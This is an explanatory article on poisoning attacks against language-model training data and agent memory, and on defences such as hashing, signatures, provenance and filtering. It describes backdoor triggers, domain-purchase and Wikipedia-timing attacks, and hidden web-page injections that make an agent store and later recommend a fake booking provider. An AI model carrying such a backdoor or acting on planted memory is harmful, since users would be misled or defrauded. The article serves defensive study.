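# Defences against poisoned training data and poisoned agent memory in language model systems

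## What poisoning is and where it can be checked

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters data that a machine learning system uses, so that a model later behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can poison a large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, through its training text, much of which comes from the public web. Many of these models also run as agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as browsing, sending email or running code. Some agents save notes in one session and retrieve them in later ones, and an attacker can poison this persistent memory too.

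Poisoned training data changes the model, so everyone who uses it gets the altered version. Poisoned memory leaves the model unchanged but corrupts the notes an agent relies on. A defender therefore has to inspect different things in each case, using different checks.

### From web pages to a deployed model

A developer first collects text, either by downloading web pages with a crawler (a program that follows links and saves what it finds) or by using a data set that someone else has compiled. The developer then removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted text. The next stage is pretraining, the first long training run, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across web-scale text. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests, so the developer trains it further. All training after pretraining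 is called post-training. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller chosen sets, such as questions paired with good answers. The developer then tests the model and deploys it.

Outsiders contribute to this process from the start. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out that anything a person publishes on a personal website or blog may become training data.

In much of the research, the attacker aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. The behaviour can range from nonsense output to compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so developers' usual tests can miss the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour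 occurs. They also check that the model still behaves normally without the trigger, since visible damage would reveal the attack.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption large models look fairly safe, because even a small percentage of their data is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time.

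The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the smallest model trained on roughly 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions. To separate the effect of model size from that of data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

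The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training to bring it out. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and is high for random text. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

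With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

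The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where developers often get examples from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate those contractors, though how practical that would be is less well studied. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the attack success rate above 80% at all three data set sizes. In equations the researchers fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size, so it barely increased as the data set grew. They caution that the exact form of the equations depends on the range of data and on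 which mathematical operations the fitting procedure may use.

Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant. The team also did not put its models through realistic post-training.

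The study did test how clean data affects a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included poison until the backdoor worked almost every time. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. On eight standard benchmarks, a Pythia model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean original, so comparing scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

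Simulated safety training worked much faster. Training on examples that paired German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to almost zero on the Pythia model, and about 100 such examples cut it to below 30% on a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favoured the defender, because the examples corrected the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A real defender would not know which behaviour to correct, and other experiments have produced backdoors that survive clean post-training.

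### Why the count matters more than the percentage

If an attack needed a fixed percentage of the training data, enlarging the data set would itself be a defence. At 0.1%, the attacker of the 13-billion-parameter model would have had to place 260 million tokens in its training set, but the experiment needed only 420,000. When an attack needs a fixed amount of poisoned data, enlarging the data set makes the attacker's task no harder, and it makes the poison rarer and so harder to find. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, notes that a few hundred files easily escape notice because training data is so large and so mixed.

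If we assume the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the largest model's data set holds 260 million documents. The 250 poisoned ones make up about one in a million, so a team that reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Spot checks help in judging the general quality of a data set, but they are almost no use against this attack.

An automatic filter can check every item. Its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. If an attacker has planted *K* poisoned documents among *N*, a filter with detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* leaves (1 − *d*) × *K* poisoned documents in the data and discards *f* × (*N* − *K*) clean ones. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be respectable in many settings, 25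 of the 250 poisoned documents remain, well under the 100 that failed in the experiments. But the filter also discards 2.6 million clean documents. Only about one flagged document in 11,500 is poisoned, and there are too many to review by hand, so the developer has to discard them all or trust a further automatic check.

The number of poisoned documents left after filtering also depends on how many the attacker planted. The same filter, which removes 90%, would leave 250 of 2,500 poisoned documents, and 250 was enough for the attack to work at every model size tested. The finding that 100 documents were too few comes from one behaviour and one training recipe, so 100 can't be treated as a safe limit. A defender who reads a detection rate in a research paper therefore needs to know how many poisoned items got through, as well as what share.

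Although the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as models grow, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". This is because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data set and the trained model with methods chosen afterwards. Getting chosen text into a developer's training set is also difficult, and Anthropic considers this a tighter limit on attackers than the number of documents. Defenders lose part of the advantage of moving second if they publish a filter or if many developers share it, because an adaptive attacker who knows the defence can change the attack to suit it.

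### How a false note gets into an agent's memory

An agent's short-term memory holds the current session and disappears when the session ends, but the agent can consult its long-term memory weeks later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term memory as a store with two operations, one that turns the agent's current context into an entry and one that fetches entries to suit a query. It helps defenders to follow an entry through four steps: writing, storing, retrieving and acting. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's piece for the security company Forcepoint, gives the everyday example of a company's travel assistant.

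The assistant is looking up travel information and opens what seems to be an ordinary weather advisory. Text hidden from human visitors lists a made-up firm, ABC Travel Support, as the official emergency booking provider and includes a request to remember it for future trips. The browsing tool passes both the visible and hidden text to the model, and the assistant saves the provider to memory as a useful fact.

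Agents can store memory entries that nobody specifically asked for. Dash and colleagues list four ways agents write to memory: an explicit request to remember something, a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, an automatic summary when a session ends or grows too long, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that defenders have to worry about any content that can influence what the agent decides to store, as well as explicit updates to memory.

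The false provider is stored alongside genuine notes about the user's preferences and the company's rules. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. The page may also change or vanish in the meantime, which would remove the best evidence.

A month later the user writes that a flight has been cancelled and asks what to do. The assistant searches its store for related notes, retrieves the one about emergency bookings and places it in its context, the text that the model reads before it replies. The assistant treats the note like anything else it has learned and recommends the fake provider. An assistant able to make bookings and payments could also book with the provider and pay it.

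The web page in this story carries a prompt injection, which hides instructions in content so that a model reading it will follow them. Attackers often use prompt injection to get into memory. An ordinary prompt injection works only when the attacker's text is in the context, while memory poisoning needs just one successful write. As David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a planted fact may come back weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. Someone has to find the planted entry and delete it, because ending the session does not remove it.

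Because of this gap in time, a defender who checks a note when the agent writes it can see where the text came from but not how the agent will use it. By the time the agent retrieves the note, its use is clear but its origin may be lost. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 test cases, includes attacks in which no single entry looks wrong when the agent stores it. In some, several entries do damage only when the agent retrieves them together; in others, an entry stays inert until a particular kind of task comes up. Across ten models with no defence in place, poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. With clean memory, the same models responded correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, so the failures came almost entirely from the poisoned memory rather than from weak models.

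Memory also gives the defender less of the advantage that Anthropic sees in training data. A training set stays the same while the developer examines it, whereas an agent takes in new pages, emails and documents every day, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again.

### Memory poisoning outside research

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in ordinary use comes from advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a lasting recommendation in an AI assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Typically, a company put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company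 as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and ready-made tools for building such buttons were freely available. Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many changed an assistant's later answers, though it says their effect varied between assistants and over time.

There is less evidence of clearly criminal use. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) for the agent OpenClaw, identified 49 as likely malicious, one of which poisons the agent's memory. VirusTotal examined what appears to be the same skill in *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) and thought its content looked like an art project or a social experiment, though its mechanism was dangerous. VirusTotal also found a skill, which its maker describes as benign, that writes lasting lines into the files OpenClaw loads at every start.

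Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a clearly hostile attack that closely resembles memory poisoning. The security firm Forever found a file of standing instructions planted on a customer's computer that told a coding agent to install a malicious package. The attack differs from memory poisoning in that the agent did not write the file, which is a kind that developers normally write. Other well-known cases are researchers' demonstrations. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), for example, Cisco's Idan Habler discusses a method, since fixed, for compromising the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. An expert whom O'Flaherty interviewed said in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came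 from researchers. The cases known by then fit that view, with the large exception of companies that poison memory to make an assistant recommend them. The record may also understate the problem, since users who get a slightly biased recommendation have little reason to report it.

### Seven places to check

A defender can intervene at seven points on these two paths. Collection and signing belong to supply-chain validation, which checks where data sets and models came from and whether they have changed on the way. It relies on provenance, a record of an item's origin and of what anyone has done to it since. Filtering is a data-level defence, which checks the training data before training begins. A model audit tests the finished model for hidden behaviour. A write-time check examines a memory entry before the agent stores it, and a read-time check examines it when the agent retrieves it.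 A memory sentinel is any automatic check that watches what enters memory, what the agent retrieves from it or what the agent does afterwards.

At each checkpoint, the defender has to trust something they cannot verify there. For example, a valid signature is good evidence that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it, but the file may already have been poisoned by then.

| Checkpoint | What the defender can see | What the defender must already trust |
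|---|---|---|
| Collection | The address of each page, its text at the time of download, and any earlier copy | The earlier copy or list of sources, and the people who control the sites |
| Signing | Whether a data set or model matches the version that its publisher signed, and who signed it | The signer, the safekeeping of the signer's key, and the state of the file before signing |
| Filtering | The text of every training example, and how it compares with the rest | The examples or the scoring model that set the standard for "clean" |
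| Model testing | The model's answers to chosen prompts and, for a defender who holds the model's parameters, its internal workings | That the tests come close enough to the unknown trigger, and any clean model used for comparison |
| Memory write | The proposed entry, the content that prompted it, and the entries already in the store | The label that gives the entry's source, and the existing entries |
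| Memory read | The current task, and all the entries that the agent has retrieved for it | The stored record of each entry's origin, and the absence of tampering since the write |
| Action | The step that the agent is about to take, such as a payment, a message or a command, and its destination | The rules that define permitted actions, and the user's request as the agent has understood it |

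## Checking data as it is collected from the web

Developers can first check training data when they collect it, but research on poisoning long skipped this stage. Researchers assumed that an attacker could alter a data set and studied the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how the altered data would get in. They found two ways in which the content a developer receives can differ from what people have reviewed, and proposed a check for each.

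### Content that changes after review

Many large data sets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the content from those addresses. Compilers publish only the addresses because storing the content costs too much or because of copyright and privacy rules. The list stays fixed after publication, but an attacker who controls a website can change what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the compiler and later users get different content from the same address.

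An attacker can cheaply gain control of images in a web data set by buying the lapsed domains that used to host them. Owners only rent domain names, and anyone can buy one that has lapsed. In 2022 the researchers looked up the domains in ten image data sets and found lapsed ones in all of them. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of the captioned-image collections LAION-400M and COYO-700M. New data sets are also at risk. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the year or so it took to compile.

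The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each data set and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent back only an error message. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. These measurements concern images, but the weakness applies to any data set distributed as a list of web addresses.

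### Publishing a hash with each address

The matching defence is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string, so the string can be used to identify the file.

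The compiler hashes each item when first collecting it and publishes the hash beside the item's address. A user's download program later hashes whatever the address returns and discards it if the two hashes differ. If the compiler's copy was clean, a poisoned replacement cannot get through.

However, the check rejects harmless changes as well as malicious ones, because resizing, cropping or recompressing an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

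Most of those changes were probably harmless. The researchers searched the larger domains in the same data set for any that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one, whose new owner answered every request with an advert. The 62% is therefore close to a false positive rate. The rate would probably be higher for web pages than for images, since a new advert, date or comment is enough to change a page's hash. A perceptual hash, which gives similar strings to images that look alike, would discard fewer images, but an attacker can alter an image without changing its perceptual hash much.

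Six data sets, including Conceptual Captions 3M and four LAION collections, now publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on. Published hashes help only if someone compares them with the downloaded files. Two older sets of face images already came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each set checked them. Three large data sets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

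The defence also requires users to trust the compiler to publish an honest list and give everyone the same one, and to trust the download program to compare the hashes. Anyone able to alter the list could replace a hash with one that matches a poisoned file, which is one reason to sign it. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of published lists, so that users can confirm that they all received the same version. A hash also protects an item only against changes made after it was computed. If a compiler adds hashes years later from a fresh download, anything an attacker has swapped in by then will pass the check.

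### Snapshots that catch a bad edit

Other data sets contain the content itself, copied from a changing source at one moment. Developers who train on Wikipedia use such snapshots because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, does not allow crawlers on the live version. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies a page before a bad edit is undone, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

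When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots, those of the English edition started on two fixed days a month and took nearly a day to work through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. An attacker who could do this could edit the article just beforehand, so that the snapshot captures the change before anyone reverts it. The researchers call this frontrunning poisoning. From their prediction errors and 18 months of records on how quickly editors revert bad edits, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits to as many as 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot.

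The researchers made no edits themselves, and they doubt that a real attacker would reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders. But earlier poisoning attacks needed far less than 6.5% of the data. Of 35 other language editions, 22 looked easier to poison than the English one, and an attacker could have poisoned a quarter of the articles in one of them. Multilingual data sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

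A snapshot is harder to poison if a bad edit has to last longer than editors need to find it. One way to do this is to collect articles in random order over a longer period, so that attackers can't predict when an article will be collected. Editors of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If a random-order snapshot took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would miss it about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24), assuming the attacker did not keep restoring the edit.

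The other way is to delay the release. Wikimedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a set period and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. It would ignore other people's changes, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would let through about a fifth as many bad edits as a five-minute wait. A delay doesn't stop edits that look valid to human readers, and it works less well for quiet articles and editions with few moderators, where bad edits last longer.

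Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to its snapshots. Wikimedia has since been replacing the process that produces them. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, gives reliability as the reason and mentions neither random order nor a review period. Another Phabricator entry describes a table of current page versions, updated daily, that feeds the new exports. Daily updates may change how predictable the timing is, but they can still copy a bad edit before anyone reverts it.

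### Pages that were malicious from the start

Hashes and delays rely on comparing content with an earlier or corrected version. If a page was already poisoned when the compiler first collected it, its hash will match on every later download. Much of the text in language model training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and no moderators review the open web as they do Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites, but they leave the problem largely open. The main obstacle for a page poisoned from the start is curation, the automatic steps that clean collected text before training.

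*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much planted text gets past these steps. It studies public comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page has comments, that a planted comment survives the page's conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set.

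The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers of their own, and 71.9% of these survived the conversion to text. Rules on matters such as length and repetition then let through 28.8% of the pages, language checks 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left. That leaves 5.5%, so the overall probability is:

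0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. They score each page as a whole, and the planted comment made little difference to the score. They removed most of the poison because it was on pages they would have dropped anyway.

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would probably need to try more pages than that, because only 23% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues classified by platform accepted comments without an account, and the estimate leaves out spam protection that is not visible in a stored page.

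Poisoning may also have little effect on a finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001% of the tokens came from texts praising one company over a rival. The largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about 2.

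Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test on pages that had already passed the filters, rewriting removed almost all of the poison that relied on odd strings. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a jailbreak trigger in 6.7%. False claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting may therefore help against backdoors with an unusual trigger, but it does much less against propaganda.

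Online adverts can also put text on other people's pages, but they did not work as a way to poison Common Crawl, which saves pages without running the scripts that load adverts. The researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advert slots.

Graf and colleagues propose that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to spot new user text. They did not test any of these measures.

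### Poison that people already publish

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, supplies websites with text and code containing deliberate errors, which the sites then serve to crawlers. Annotators found defects in 68% of a sample of its output. The researchers ran the output through reconstructions of four public curation pipelines. The reconstructed StarCoder2 pipeline, which filters code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files.

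The three text pipelines gave very different results:

| Share of documents that pass | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM-baseline blocked nearly all of the poisoned text, but also nearly all of the genuine documentation. Most of the poisoned text failed one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and genuine documentation failed it even more often. Zhang and colleagues also tested poisoned examples from three published attacks, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean versions. In these tests, the pipelines filtered documents by their form, not by whether their content was true or safe.

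Small amounts of this material have already reached public archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites whose addresses users had shared on Reddit. Of these, 14 came from Poison Fountain and the rest came from tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages. The researchers also searched two 2025 crawls within FineWeb, a released training set, and found one tarpit page. They did not train a model on this material, so its effect on models is unknown.

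A developer could have blocked those three sites by address, since their operators or users had made them public. But Common Crawl also stored 4,353 documents from two sites that none of the Reddit posts had disclosed, both run by the creator of another tarpit. A blocklist drawn from the posts would have missed almost nine in ten of the captured documents.

An attacker could also scatter small, harmless-looking fragments across many websites in the hope that crawlers will collect them, a method that Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) call Stealth Pretraining Seeding in *PermaFrost-Attack*. They argue that filters would struggle to notice such fragments, but their experiment does not test this. Pretraining was too large to study directly, so they fine-tuned six existing models to drop their refusals when a trigger appeared.

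The trigger turned a refusal into compliance on 12% to 24% of test prompts, depending on the model, but in three of the six models it turned compliance into refusal more often than the reverse. The paper gives reason to take the threat seriously, but no evidence on how much seeded text would survive collection and curation.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI systems by flooding the web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic. Their article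 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes influencing chatbots as the network's "potential intent".

Much of the alarm comes from a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories spread by a Russian disinformation network, and they repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "retrieved data". A chatbot with web search can repeat a claim from a page that its model never trained on. The company that runs the chatbot can then block the site from its search results without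 retraining the model.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of disinformation and little evidence of grooming. They tested four chatbots with 13 prompts. In that audit, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers attribute these references to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources in search results. Both tests were small and used different questions, so neither rate is a good guide to what ordinary users see.

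*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion items a month. The articles are therefore available to developers who train on Common Crawl, but developers filter the archive, so their presence does not show that any model has learned from them. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda articles, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of them appeared.

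DFRLab's tests of older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. The audit shows that propaganda can reach a model through its training data, but a large presence in the archive does not guarantee that it will.

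The developers of TildeOpen removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. They believed they were the first to do this. Such a filter works regardless of a page's text, but it catches only sites that someone has already identified. Because the Pravda network mostly copies its articles from other sources, the same claims can still enter the data through sources that are not on the list.

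## Signatures and provenance records for data sets and models

One team publishes a data set, a website hosts it, another team downloads it and trains a model on it, and others adapt that model. At any of these points, someone could substitute an altered copy of the data set or model. Digital signatures let a recipient detect the substitution, and provenance records help the recipient work out where a file came from and how its maker produced it.

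### What a digital signature proves

A signer holds a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. To sign a file, a program hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. The check fails if even one byte has changed or if the signature came from a different key.

Signing a list of web addresses protects it better than publishing hashes alone, because someone who alters the list can't produce a matching signature without the private key.

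A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content was clean. Attackers can sign files with their own keys, so the recipient has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept.

In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. According to Google (2023), such a model would either fail signature verification or be traceable to the person who signed it. If it passes verification, users are protected only if they check that the signer is the developer they expected.

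### Signing a model or data set with many files

A large model usually consists of several files of weights (its parameters), a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A data set may have thousands of files. If each file were signed separately, someone could combine genuine files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format that covers the whole collection with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format.

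The signing program hashes each file and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate signature file, leaving the original files unchanged. To verify the files, the recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest and the signer's identity, then hashes each file again and compares the results with the manifest.

The signer can use a long-lived key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer proves an identity, such as an email account or an automated build process, and receives a certificate that soon expires, so there is no permanent key to guard. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so others can still check it after the certificate expires.

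OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub (a site for sharing models), selects it for deployment or uses it as an input to another model. A hub can also display the result on the model's page. In the approach described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can either run the check themselves or trust the hub's result.

Signing can begin before a model is finished. During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can resume after an interruption. Signing them prevents an attacker from slipping in a corrupted checkpoint before a restart. But according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), Google's signing library leaves checkpoint signing off by default because checkpoints are so large that signing them can delay training.

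The delay comes from hashing, which has to read every byte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte and that every change requires a new hash and signature. It proposes hashing on the graphics processors that already hold the model, using a Merkle tree, which hashes the file in blocks, then hashes those hashes in groups until one remains. When one block changes, the program recomputes only that block's hash and the few above it.

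### Recording how a file was made

A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced. It supplies some of the information that a signature on the file alone lacks. The most widely used framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grew out of Google's internal controls. For ordinary software, an attestation records which system built a package, from which source code and with which settings, so a user can reject a package that did not come from the expected source and build system.

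SLSA also sets levels for how far a user can rely on the record. According to SLSA (2026), Build Level 2 requires a hosted build service that authenticates the provenance. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence one another and that the steps of a build cannot reach the signing key. Without this isolation, malicious code inside a build can obtain a genuine attestation for a malicious package.

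Chaudhuri and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI by treating a training run as a build, with the training code and data sets as inputs and the model as output. The scheme's higher levels are hard to reach because training is long and expensive, often involves unscripted steps, and runs on specialised hardware that is difficult to isolate.

Data sets pose a further problem because developers repeatedly clean, merge and extend them, often without assigning a new version number. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend storing each transformed data set separately, with its own provenance document that links to the original. They had not settled how detailed the record should be. A developer could list only the address of each data set, or could store a hash of every example. The detailed record would take more work, but developers could use it to check whether a poisoned document discovered later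 had been in a model's training set.

Google found that provenance is hard to add to existing training systems. It considered three ways to collect provenance: having the software that loads and saves files log each use, extracting it from general system logs, or running each job in a sandbox that blocks any input the job has not declared. The first method can miss files that a job reads by another route, and system logs are hard to match to particular data sets. The sandbox gives the most complete record, but the whole organisation has to use it.

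### Linking one signed file to the next

A chain of signatures can break even when every signature in it is valid. Many people run quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision to fit on cheaper hardware and are usually made by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains that the developer signs the original weights and the quantizer signs the smaller file, but no signature links the two. A dishonest quantizer could therefore add a backdoor and still give the file a valid signature.

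The paper's remedy is a signed manifest of the quantizer's inputs, including a hash of the original weights, the settings and any calibration data (data that guides how to round the weights). Anyone can then repeat the conversion and compare the result with the published file. In a pilot on one repository, the researchers reproduced an intermediate conversion exactly from the developer's weights. The manifest shows which calibration data the quantizer used, but not whether that data was harmless.

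This method works because quantization takes little compute to repeat. Few outsiders can afford to repeat a pretraining run, so a user usually has to rely on the developer's signed statement that a model was trained on a particular data set.

### Bills of materials and admission checks

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. An AI bill of materials also lists data sets, pretrained models and training processes. If a data set turns out to be poisoned, an organisation with complete lists can find every model trained on it.

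In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic gate that checks provenance records for every file before training, fine-tuning or deployment. The developer signs claims about the data, code, software and settings behind a model, and binds them to the model's hash. A second set of claims covers the model's release, such as whether the files contain executable code and what security scans found. The gate then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine.

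In a worked example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and uses a file format that can run code on loading, so the proposed gate quarantines it. Their position paper includes a plan for experiments but no results yet. The proposal also offers limited protection against poisoning because, as they acknowledge, scanning files cannot fully detect a subtle backdoor in the weights.

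### Maturity levels and government guidance

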